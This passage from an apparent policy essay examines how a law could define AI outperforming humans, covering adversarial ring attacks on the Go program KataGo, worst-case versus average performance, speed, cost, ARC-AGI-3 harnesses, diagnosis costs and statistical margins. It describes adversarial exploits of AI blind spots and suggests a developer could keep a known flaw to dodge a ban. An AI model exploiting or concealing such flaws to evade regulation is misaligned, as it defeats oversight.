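| Defence | Win rate of a new opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on example positions with rings (KataGo's own method) | 92% |
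| Nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents | 90% |
| A new program built on a different type of neural network | 78% |

The opponent that won 92% of its games used a slightly varied version of the original ring attack, and adapting it took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. Another opponent won 91% of its games against a KataGo version trained in the same way by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds of training, the opponent that won 90% of its games needed 26% of the computing power that had gone into the program, and another won 81% with less than 5%.

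The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents it had trained against, and it was harder for new ones to beat when it searched deeply. KataGo's May 2024 version lost 56% of games to a new opponent at a very deep search, far fewer than the original lost at a shallower one. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make attacks on KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. But people can learn to defend against the ring attack after a short explanation, whereas Tseng and colleagues found that the programs handled each variation as if it were largely new.

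### Does a beatable program outperform humans?

KataGo far outperforms humans at Go by the definition most benchmarks use, which is average performance over the games people actually play. It beats every human in ordinary games, and fewer than one game in a thousand contains the kind of position it misjudges.

Marcus's blog post *David beats Go-liath* argues the opposite, that the strongest programs aren't superhuman because strong human players can now beat them. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the Go researchers, who said that people had been "far too hasty" in calling machines superhuman.

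Commenters on the post objected that a program, not a person, had found the winning strategy, using a large amount of computing power and unlimited access to the system it attacked. If someone questioned a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and then used what they had learned to beat him, it would be unclear who deserved the credit. The post's author replied that chess players have always prepared with computers, friends and books, and that only the result of the match counts.

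The two sides disagree mainly about the conditions of the task. KataGo outperforms all humans who play it without preparation, but not those who have studied a frozen copy of it. Allowing that study is realistic, although it may seem unfair because nobody can make a frozen copy of a human champion. Companies sell identical copies of their AI systems, and a trick that works on one copy will usually work on all of them. A human champion who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo kept losing to it until its developers retrained it.

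Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American that his team had started to say "typically superhuman" instead of just "superhuman", and Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". A law could adopt the same distinction, but it would have to specify average or worst-case performance, because "outperform all humans" could mean either.

As with reliability, the stricter test is better suited to a rule that permits AI than to one that bans it. A system that one trick can defeat could still do great harm to everyone who doesn't know the trick. A developer could also leave a known flaw in a powerful system to keep it outside a ban based on worst-case performance. The worst case matters much more when a law lets an AI replace people, particularly if someone would profit from the AI's failure.

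The contract checker would face this risk. Suppose a few companies discover a wording of the forbidden clause that the AI clears 95% of the time but the lawyers read as easily as any other. If 1% of the client's contracts used the wording, the AI's severe failure rate would rise from 0.5% to about 1.4%, and the weight at which the lawyers do better would fall from 21 to about 5. The original test of 1,000 contracts couldn't have revealed this, because nobody had thought of the wording.

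An examiner could look for such wordings in advance by paying people to get dangerous clauses past both the AI and the lawyers, since skilled drafters can fool lawyers too. Two of the criteria that Tseng and colleagues used for Go would carry over. They asked whether an attacker could make the program commit losing blunders that a human would not, and how much computing power it took to train an opponent that could beat it. For the contracts, the second could be the number of hours a hired drafter needs to find a wording that works, measured separately for the AI and the lawyers.

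## Speed and cost per task

The contract AI takes one minute and costs $0.50 per contract, while a lawyer takes 30 minutes and costs $60. These differences have not affected the verdict so far, because average scores, reliability and severe failures all concern the quality of the work. But a client would probably notice that the AI is thirty times faster before noticing a six-point difference in accuracy, and some definitions of advanced AI include speed or cost.

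### Two ways to compare speed

An examiner can give the AI and the humans the same amount of time and compare their scores, or set a required score and compare how long each takes to reach it. The two methods can produce different winners when extra time helps one side more than the other.

Suppose the examiner repeats the contract test with different time limits. The new figures are invented, like the old ones.

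| Time allowed per contract | Lawyers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 97% | 96% |

The AI's accuracy is 36 percentage points higher than the lawyers' at one minute and 6 points higher at half an hour, but one point lower at two hours. The AI reaches 90% accuracy thirty times sooner than the lawyers do, but only the lawyers reach 97%, which takes them two hours.

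The AI's scores stay flat over time on the assumption that it makes the same errors on every run. If its errors varied independently between runs, it could use the extra time to take a majority vote of three runs, and the resulting score of 99.5% would put it ahead of the lawyers at two hours as well.

In RE-Bench (2024), METR gave AI agents and human experts a set of machine-learning research tasks. With a budget of two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Epoch AI suspected that the human teams in its FrontierMath competition would likewise have gained more from extra time than the AI.

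The agents in RE-Bench are long out of date, and the point where people overtake AI has almost certainly moved to much longer tasks. It may not have disappeared, since METR still found models weaker on tasks that need judgement in its November 2026 update. METR's time horizon can't settle this because it doesn't measure how long the AI takes.

### Does equal quality at greater speed count?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If the contract AI scored 90%, the same as the average lawyer, but still took one minute, its speed would count in its favor under Bostrom's definition, while a comparison of average scores would show a tie.

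On some tasks a late answer is worthless. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. The time limit is part of such a task, so speed already affects the score. Speed is a separate question only when the task has no deadline or a generous one.

One reason to leave speed out is that people can finish a job sooner by hiring more people, if the work divides into separate pieces. The AI needs 16 hours and 40 minutes for the 1,000 contracts. Thirty lawyers working at the same time would take about as long, and together they would charge $60,000, the same as one lawyer working alone.

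Thirty lawyers can't read a single contract thirty times as fast as one lawyer, and a thousand mathematicians can't speed up a proof a thousandfold if each step depends on the one before. On work like that, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could do in a day what takes the person almost three years, and hiring more people wouldn't match that speed. Equal quality at far greater speed therefore seems to count as outperforming humans on tasks that people can't divide among themselves, and much less so on tasks they can, such as reading a pile of contracts.

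Speed also depends on hardware and network connections, which have little to do with intelligence. Burnell and colleagues consider speed partly cognitive, since a good strategy solves a problem sooner, but they leave it out of their ten faculties because of these other factors. They still recommend measuring it on all ten. If a law counted speed, the same model could cross the threshold by running on faster chips.

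By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes speed among the ten abilities on which it scores AI systems, and gives it a tenth of the total weight. Psychologists use these abilities to describe human intelligence. The speed score covers reading, writing, simple arithmetic and reaction times, among other things. OpenAI's GPT-5 got only three of the ten points for speed in 2025, because it handled text and numbers quickly but was slow with images and sound. The phrase "human cognitive performance" in the Sanders–Casar definition could therefore include speed, if a court looked to psychology for its meaning.

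Any human step in the process reduces the AI's speed advantage. If an AI reviews a contract in one minute and a lawyer takes 30, the AI is thirty times as fast. If a lawyer then spends ten minutes checking each of the AI's verdicts, a contract takes 11 minutes, and the advantage falls to less than threefold. Even if the AI took no time, the advantage would be only threefold.

### Counting actions instead of minutes

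ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that resemble simple video games, measures a kind of speed by counting players' actions. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it counts actions that affect the game, such as key presses and clicks, but not thinking, however long it takes. The foundation also considered measuring time, computing power and data, but chose actions because they can be counted for both people and AI, and because a system that tries things blindly will use a lot of them.

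Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranked those who had finished by their number of actions and took the middle person as the human baseline. If *h* is that person's number of actions and *a* is the AI's, the score for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Each level's score is the number of actions the person needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Without squaring, the second AI would score 50%, which the foundation thought too generous for such wasteful play. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%.

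The formula above is from *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program. The foundation's paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 132% on a level, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.

The cap prevents a shortcut on one level from inflating the whole score, but it also hides large leads. An AI reaches the 115% cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the person. If it uses half as many, it gets no further credit, although the uncapped formula would give 400%. *VISTA* therefore also reports the total number of actions.

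A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who gives up halfway gets nothing for the remaining levels, and someone who finishes with 40% more actions than the baseline scores about 51%. A law that required an AI to match "humans" on this test would need to specify whether that meant 100% or something closer to 48%.

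### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from harnesses that differ in what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The second harness uses OpenAI features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations when they no longer fit.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
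|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Memory affected the model's score far more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's memory features and reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 34 points higher than its own best result on the standard harness. It also cost less to run, because it didn't have to work out the game again before each move.

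OpenAI had already found this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game's history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth.

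Readers who missed the change of harness got an exaggerated idea of the progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness with memory seems closer to fair for comparing AI with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after each move. It still isn't perfectly fair, because the human testers had no scratch pad, and a stored record of everything a model has thought is more like a scratch pad than human memory. The foundation also had good reason to distrust harnesses tailored to the test, because one of them raised the score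 of an older model, Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

With the better memory and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It clearly outperformed people by the test's own measure, but not by cost. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 per session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, roughly 27 times what testers were paid per attempt before bonuses. Even if only two testers in ten had finished a game, ARC Prize would have paid about $69 per finished game.

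ARC Prize also points out that the fee mostly pays for the testers' time and willingness, while the AI's cost is closer to the cost of energy. The energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity, so the AI is about half a million times as expensive by that measure. An employer would compare the AI's cost with the fee, since hiring a person means paying for their time.

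### Cost per correct answer

The cost per correct answer is the price per contract divided by the share judged correctly. This is $60 / 0.90 = $66.67 for the average lawyer and $0.50 / 0.96 = $0.52 for the AI. By this measure the AI is 128 times cheaper, compared with 120 times by price alone.

However, the measure treats a wrong answer as money wasted and nothing worse, when a severe failure can cost the client far more than the checking did. A fuller cost per contract is

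price + ordinary error rate × cost of an ordinary error + severe failure rate × cost of a severe failure

If an ordinary error costs $60 for a second reading and a severe failure costs *L*, the full cost per contract is $2.60 + 0.005*L* for the AI and $65.88 + 0.002*L* for the lawyer. The AI is cheaper until *L* reaches about $21,100, compared with $1,260 when the cost of checking was left out. If *L* is $100,000, the AI costs about $503 per contract and the lawyer about $266.

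If a client pays a lawyer to read every contract in full after the AI has finished, the total price is $60.50 and the client saves nothing. A ten-minute review would cost $20, bringing the total to $20.50, which is about a third of the lawyer's price but 41 times the AI's.

If a lawyer decided only the 115 or so contracts on which the erratic AI's three runs disagree, the price would rise from $1.50 to $8.40 per contract and overall accuracy would fall from 99.5% to 98.8%. Accuracy would fall because the AI's majority answer is right on 96% of those contracts, while an average lawyer would be right on 90% if they are no harder than the rest. A human check is worth its price only if the checker does better than the AI on the contracts in question or catches the severe failures that matter most.

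### What a mathematical proof costs

Some work is hard to do but easy to check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. The AI has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that software can check it instead of an expert.

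Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours of working time and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It succeeded every time on the two it had already solved, but on two of the others it succeeded only once in three attempts. The total bill was over $220,000, and the cost per solution depends on how many of the failed attempts we count.

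| What the cost includes | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|
| Only the two successful attempts in the official test | $218 and $247 |
| The whole official test (about $20,000 for two solutions) | About $10,000 |
| All attempts (over $220,000 for five solutions) | Over $44,000 |

The last two rows are calculated like the $0.52 for the contracts, by dividing the price of all answers, right and wrong, by the number of right ones. The first row would be relevant only to someone who knew in advance which problems the AI could solve.

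The test has no human cost to compare with the AI's, because mathematicians hadn't solved any of its 68 problems. The AI solved two, outperforming everyone who had tried them, and failed on the other 66, as people had. Some of Erdős's problems have attracted little attention, so we don't know how hard anyone had tried.

The budget also makes the score depend on each company's standard prices, which Epoch AI uses to measure spending. Outside the official test, GPT-6 Astra solved two more problems, for $405 and $363. If OpenAI had charged 26% less, both solutions would have cost under $300, with no change to the model's ability.

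A low score at $300 per problem does not show what AI can do with more money or other methods. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Requiring a Lean proof also adds expense. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's ordinary proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

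### Plotting accuracy against cost

Microsoft's AI researchers measured accuracy and cost separately in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. An AI model with the full case file supplies the answers, and another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

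"Cost" here means the patient's medical bill, calculated as $300 per visit plus the price of each test at a large American health system. It excludes the cost of running the AI, about $0.15 per case. The researchers tested 21 doctors, off-the-shelf models, and MAI-DxO, a system in which one model plays five doctors with different jobs. For example, one challenges the leading diagnosis and another vetoes expensive tests that would add little information.

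| | Correct diagnoses | Medical cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

MAI-DxO with a budget is more accurate and cheaper than the doctors, so it is preferable whatever a correct diagnosis is worth. The same is true of GPT-4o. On a graph of accuracy against cost, the Pareto frontier is the line through the options that nothing else beats on both counts. Nori and colleagues found that the doctors were below this line at every price.

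o3 was more accurate than the doctors but cost $4,887 more per case, so a rule based only on "better at lower cost" can't rank them. Comparing them requires putting a value on a correct diagnosis. The extra cost of o3 is about $8,300 for each additional correct diagnosis, which many patients would consider a bargain. Moving from the budgeted version of MAI-DxO to the combined panels costs about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis, which a health service might reasonably refuse to pay.

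Critics mainly doubted that the test resembled medical practice. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 generalists were too few and had no access to textbooks or colleagues, and that the journal publishes cases because they are unusual. They also noted that the work had not been peer reviewed and that nobody had verified the claimed savings in a clinic.

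Nori and colleagues barred search engines because the doctors could have found the original cases online, and they admit that generalists would normally refer patients like those in the study to specialists. None of the patients was healthy, so the study couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. This limits the cost figures as much as the accuracy figures, since unnecessary tests on healthy people could be a large part of real medical costs. The doctors spent only 11.8 minutes per case on average, although they had no time limit.

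Later results suggest that the savings depend on the model and the patients. *GraphDx (2026)*, which presents a rival system, reports that MAI-DxO, running on the model DeepSeek-V3, was less accurate than the rival on real hospital records and cost $1,497 per case, compared with $340 for the rival. The researchers had an interest in that result, and they used a different model from o3. Still, a cost advantage that depends on the choice of cases is a poor basis for a general claim that AI outperforms doctors.

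### Definitions that require cheapness

Some definitions include price. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers in its surveys when unaided machines will be able to do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Replacement AI" as AI that performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, which would make human labour economically obsolete. Unlike their definition of AGI, it includes physical work.

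The same list follows Bostrom in defining superintelligence by cognitive performance alone, and does not mention price. The Sanders–Casar press releases do not mention price either when they describe the systems to be banned. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly separate ability from economic value. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

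A definition that requires cheapness makes sense if the concern is jobs. An employer has little reason to replace a lawyer who charges $60 with an equally good AI that costs $1,000. But under such a definition an AI can start to outperform people without getting any better. If the AI's price falls by a factor *r* each year, it reaches the human price after

years = ln(AI price / human price) / ln(r)

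If an AI's cost per task starts at $1,000 and falls fivefold each year, it reaches $60 after ln(16.7) / ln(5), or about 1.7 years. The AI would make the same mistakes on the same contracts throughout that time.

The result is sensitive to the rate, and researchers disagree about the rate.

| Yearly fall in the price of the task | Time until $1,000 becomes $60 |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.1 years |
| Fivefold | 1.7 years |
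| Ninefold | 1.3 years |
| Fiftyfold | 9 months |
| 900-fold | 5 months |

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It cautioned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last. These estimates use the price per token (a token is a short piece of text, and companies bill by the token). The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and a newer model that reasons at length may use many more than an older one. The cost per task can therefore fall more slowly than the price per token, or even rise.

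In the ARC-AGI-3 results, GPT-6 Astra's bill for the same 55 games ranged from $17,332 to $49,791, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. A forecast based on token prices alone would have missed all of that variation.

If an AI had to be cheaper than humans to count as outperforming them, a developer could also avoid a ban by charging $61 per contract, as long as the rule used the price to customers. The regulator could use the cost of running the system instead, but would then need access to the company's accounts. If lawyers cut their fees to compete, the same AI could also stop counting as outperforming them, even though nobody had become better or worse at reading contracts.

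### Abilities that are dangerous at any price

Price is a much weaker reason to leave an AI out of a law meant to prevent disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues' list also includes "Pandemic AI", which can design and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on systems such as power grids. Neither definition requires the AI to be cheaper than a human expert. A government or criminal group that wanted such an attack might pay a thousand times what a specialist would charge, particularly if no specialist would agree to do it.

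A high price offers some protection. Most individuals can't afford an attack that costs $200,000, and a company is more likely to notice a customer who spends that much. But if the price falls fivefold each year, $200,000 becomes $1,600 in three years. A regulator who waited for a dangerous ability to become affordable would have little time to act, and many people might already have copies of the system.

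Even when the law ignores price, the test needs a budget. More money buys more attempts and longer runs, so what the AI can do depends on how much the tester spends. Epoch AI's limit of $300 per problem is a clear rule, but the same system solved more than twice as many problems in later attempts. For a law about jobs, the natural budget is what an employer would pay a person for the same work, such as $60 for a contract. A law about catastrophic misuse would need a far larger budget, based on what a determined attacker could afford.

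## How large a lead "significantly outperform" requires

The contract AI judged 96% of the contracts correctly, and the best of the twenty lawyers judged 95%. If told that the AI "significantly" outperformed this lawyer, a statistician could take the word to mean that the one-point lead is unlikely to be luck, a client that it is large enough to make a difference, and someone who fears losing control of AI that no person or team could still catch up. The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word without making clear which meaning its signatories had in mind.

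### Why statistical significance doesn't measure size

A lead is statistically significant if two equally good performers would rarely differ by that much by chance. To check this, researchers usually divide the lead by its standard error, which is roughly how much the measured lead would vary if they repeated the test with new contracts. Equally good performers end up two or more standard errors apart in only about one test in twenty, so researchers commonly treat 2 as the threshold.

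If the AI and the best lawyer make their mistakes independently, the standard error over *n* contracts is

standard error = √((0.96 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.05) / n)

| Contracts tested | Lead | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | 0.93 points | 1.1 | −0.8 to 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.29 points | 3.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 points |
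| 100,000 | 1 point | 0.09 points | 10.8 | 0.8 to 1.2 points |

The lead is the same in every row, at one fewer mistake per hundred contracts. It could easily be luck in a test of 1,000 contracts and almost certainly isn't in a test of 10,000, but the benefit to the client is equally small in both. Even a lead of a tenth of a point would become statistically significant after about 380,000 contracts. The lawyer would need some 95 years to review that many, but a test of that size is practical for quick tasks such as labelling images.

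A large lead can also fail to reach statistical significance on a small test. The AI is six points ahead of a typical lawyer who scores 90%, but on 100 contracts that lead is only 1.7 standard errors. A developer who wanted to avoid a finding that its AI "significantly" outperforms lawyers could ask for a short test.

Whether the lead is statistically significant also depends on which contracts each side gets wrong. If the best lawyer also misjudged all 40 contracts that the AI got wrong, the AI's lead would still be one point, but its standard error would fall to about 0.3 points, and 1,000 contracts would be enough to make it highly significant.

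### A scale that counts standard errors

At least one proposed definition of superintelligence measures the lead this way. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks AI systems in levels, as the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. At the top level, superintelligence, the AI must beat groups of human experts on every family of tasks by what he calls a "superhuman margin". For each family, the margin is

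m = (AI's average score − experts' average score) / (s / √n)

where *n* is the number of items in the family and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two sides. The AI passes if *m* reaches a threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2.

Rearranging the formula shows the problem:

m = √n × (lead / s)

Adding more items of the same kind barely changes the lead or *s*, but it increases √n, so four times as many items double the margin and a hundred times as many multiply it by ten. In the contract example, *s* is about 29 points, so the smallest lead that passes is 1.9 points on 1,000 contracts, 0.6 points on 10,000 and 0.2 points on 100,000. Chojecki allows families of as few as five items, where an AI would need a lead about 45 times as large to pass as it would on 10,000.

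Chojecki also wants the threshold published in advance and the experts tested under the same conditions as the AI, and he adds five further requirements for superintelligence, including low cost and continued self-improvement. A long test would therefore not make an ordinary system superintelligent on this scale. But it could give any system with a tiny real lead a "superhuman margin", a phrase that suggests a much larger lead.

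The formula also leaves out the luck of which lawyers were tested, because *s* measures only how results vary between items. The best score among twenty lawyers would vary by about 1.6 points from one group to another, which is more than the AI's lead. Testing a million contracts would establish that the AI beats this lawyer, but would give little evidence about whether it would beat the best lawyer in another group.

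### How medicine fixes a margin before a trial

Drug regulators have long had to decide how large a difference matters, and they expect that size to be set before anyone sees the results. When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo would often be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. They try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on these trials.

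Researchers first use earlier trials to estimate the existing drug's full effect compared with a placebo, which the FDA calls M1. A new drug that was worse by the full M1 might have no effect, so M1 is the largest acceptable margin. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin, M2, so that the new drug keeps a worthwhile part of the benefit. The new drug passes if the 95% confidence interval for its shortfall lies entirely below the chosen margin.

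Suppose an existing drug cuts deaths from 20% to 12%. M1 is then eight percentage points. If doctors think a new drug should keep at least half the benefit, M2 is four points. A trial that finds the new drug is between one point better and three points worse than the existing one would meet M2. If the range extended to five points worse, the trial would meet only the looser M1.

A drug can even pass while being statistically significantly worse than the old one. If the confidence interval runs from half a point worse to two points worse, the new drug is almost certainly inferior, but by less than the four points doctors had agreed to tolerate. Showing that a difference exists is a separate step from judging that it matters, and an AI law could separate the two in the same way.

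M1 comes from data, whereas M2 rests on clinical judgement. EFSPI, a European federation of drug-company statisticians, objected to this in its comments on FDA's 2010 draft guidance. It called the choice of M2 "subjective" and probably often poorly understood, and proposed that beating M1 should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version offered no new definition of M2. EMA, the European drug regulator, expects companies to justify each margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no single rule could cover every situation. After decades of practice, neither regulator has found a formula that replaces judgement about how much difference matters.

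### The 50% rule for COVID-19 vaccines

FDA rarely sets a numerical threshold for a whole class of products, but it did so for COVID-19 vaccines in June 2020. A vaccine had to be at least 50% effective in a trial against placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. Fink's presentation to FDA's vaccine advisers that October, *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), confirmed both figures and applied them to emergency authorisation too.

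Efficacy here means the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness among the vaccinated / rate of illness on placebo)

Requiring a measured efficacy of at least 50% rules out vaccines that probably do too little, however large the trial. If 10,000 people fell ill in the placebo group and 8,000 in a vaccinated group of the same size, the difference would be about 15 standard errors, but the vaccine would fail because it was only 20% effective. Requiring a lower bound above 30% rules out vaccines whose measured efficacy may be due to luck in a small trial. A vaccine with a measured efficacy of exactly 50% would need about 150 cases in total to pass, but only about 36 to show that it had any effect.

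Peter Marks, the director of FDA's vaccine centre, said of the 50% threshold, "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No" (Mezher 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). He explained that a much lower threshold might let through vaccines with very little effect. If FDA had demanded 70% or 80%, there might have been no vaccine until most people had already caught the disease. The threshold was the minimum the agency would accept, and Marks still thought that eradicating the virus would probably take a vaccine about 70% effective.

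Fink gave further reasons for not going lower. People who received a weak vaccine might stop taking precautions, and its arrival might delay better ones. Later vaccines might also be approved for being only slightly worse than the weak one, so that quality fell a little each time, which is known as bio-creep. An AI law could allow creep in the other direction. If a regulator allowed any model only slightly better than the last one it allowed, the lead over people could grow without limit even though each model complied with the rule. Comparing each model with the same human baseline avoids this.

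Heidt's *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* reported that experts disagreed about whether 50% was too low or too demanding. FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023) dropped both numbers, and companies need only ensure that their figures are "appropriately justified". A regulator could set the margin for an AI law in the same way and revise it as evidence came in, which would be harder if the number were in the statute.

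A regulator could apply the same kind of rule to the contracts, requiring a measured lead of at least three points and a lower confidence bound above one point. The AI leads a typical lawyer by six points, with a confidence interval of about 3.8 to 8.2 points on 1,000 contracts, so it would pass. It would almost certainly fail against the best lawyer, and testing more contracts would make failure even more likely.

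The figures of three and one are still arbitrary, but the client could replace them with a calculation. If each mistake requires a $60 second reading, a one-point lead saves $600 per thousand contracts and a six-point lead saves $3,600. If using the AI added $1,000 of administration per thousand contracts, a one-point lead wouldn't cover it, even before counting the cost of checking and of severe failures.

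### Ratings and handicaps

Some activities already have units for leads that people understand without statistics. Chess uses the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which turns the gap between two players into a prediction of their results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is one player's lead in Elo points, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player with a 100-point lead should score 0.64 per game on average. A 400-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. A rule that required a 400-point lead would therefore require the AI to score about ten points in every eleven games.

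The rating gap has this meaning only when both ratings come from the same pool of games. The best human players have ratings somewhat above 2,800, from games against other people, while the strongest programs get theirs mostly from games against other programs. The difference between their ratings is therefore based on few games between people and programs.

An Elo lead also depends on what counts as a game, which is obvious in chess but not elsewhere. Rating the contract AI against the best lawyer would require deciding how many contracts make up one game. The figures below assume that mistakes are independent and count a tie as half a win.

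| One contest is | AI's expected score | AI's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 contract | 0.505 | 3 |
| 1,000 contracts | 0.86 | 315 |
| 10,000 contracts | 0.9997 | About 1,400 |

Luck matters less in a longer contest, just as it does in a longer test, so the AI's Elo lead grows even though its lead in accuracy stays at one point. A law that used Elo ratings for professional work would have to specify the size of the contest, ideally the size of a normal job.

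Measuring the lead by handicap avoids some of these difficulties. In chess, the stronger player can start without a pawn, a knight or the queen, and in Go the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. The lead is the handicap that makes the contest even. This measure remains informative when an AI wins nearly every normal game and its Elo lead depends on a few rare losses. But it doesn't give a proper scale, since nobody can say that a knight is exactly three times as large a handicap as a pawn for every pair of players.

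In office work, a handicap could give the humans more time or more colleagues. In the contract test with different time limits, the lawyers would match the AI if they had between half an hour and two hours, so a time handicap of 30 to 120 times would make the contest even. A majority vote of three average lawyers would more than make up the difference if their mistakes are independent.

### Money raised for charity

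Most ways of scoring persuasion would be contentious, but fundraising has an obvious one, the amount donated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. The firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Members of the public messaged with either the AI or a canvasser for about ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group had a conversation about something else.

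The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person above the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, with a lead of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

The lead in pence is a better guide than the ratio. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, mostly because the control group had only 341 people. If the 14.7-pence lead is right, the AI could have been about two to eleven times as effective. The ratio also leaves out what people would have given anyway. If, hypothetically, the control group had donated 30 pence on average, people who talked to the AI would have given about 51 pence, only 1.4 times the roughly 37 pence given by those who talked to a canvasser.

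Hackenburg and colleagues also measured opinions by asking people how far they agreed with a political position, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than canvassers did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

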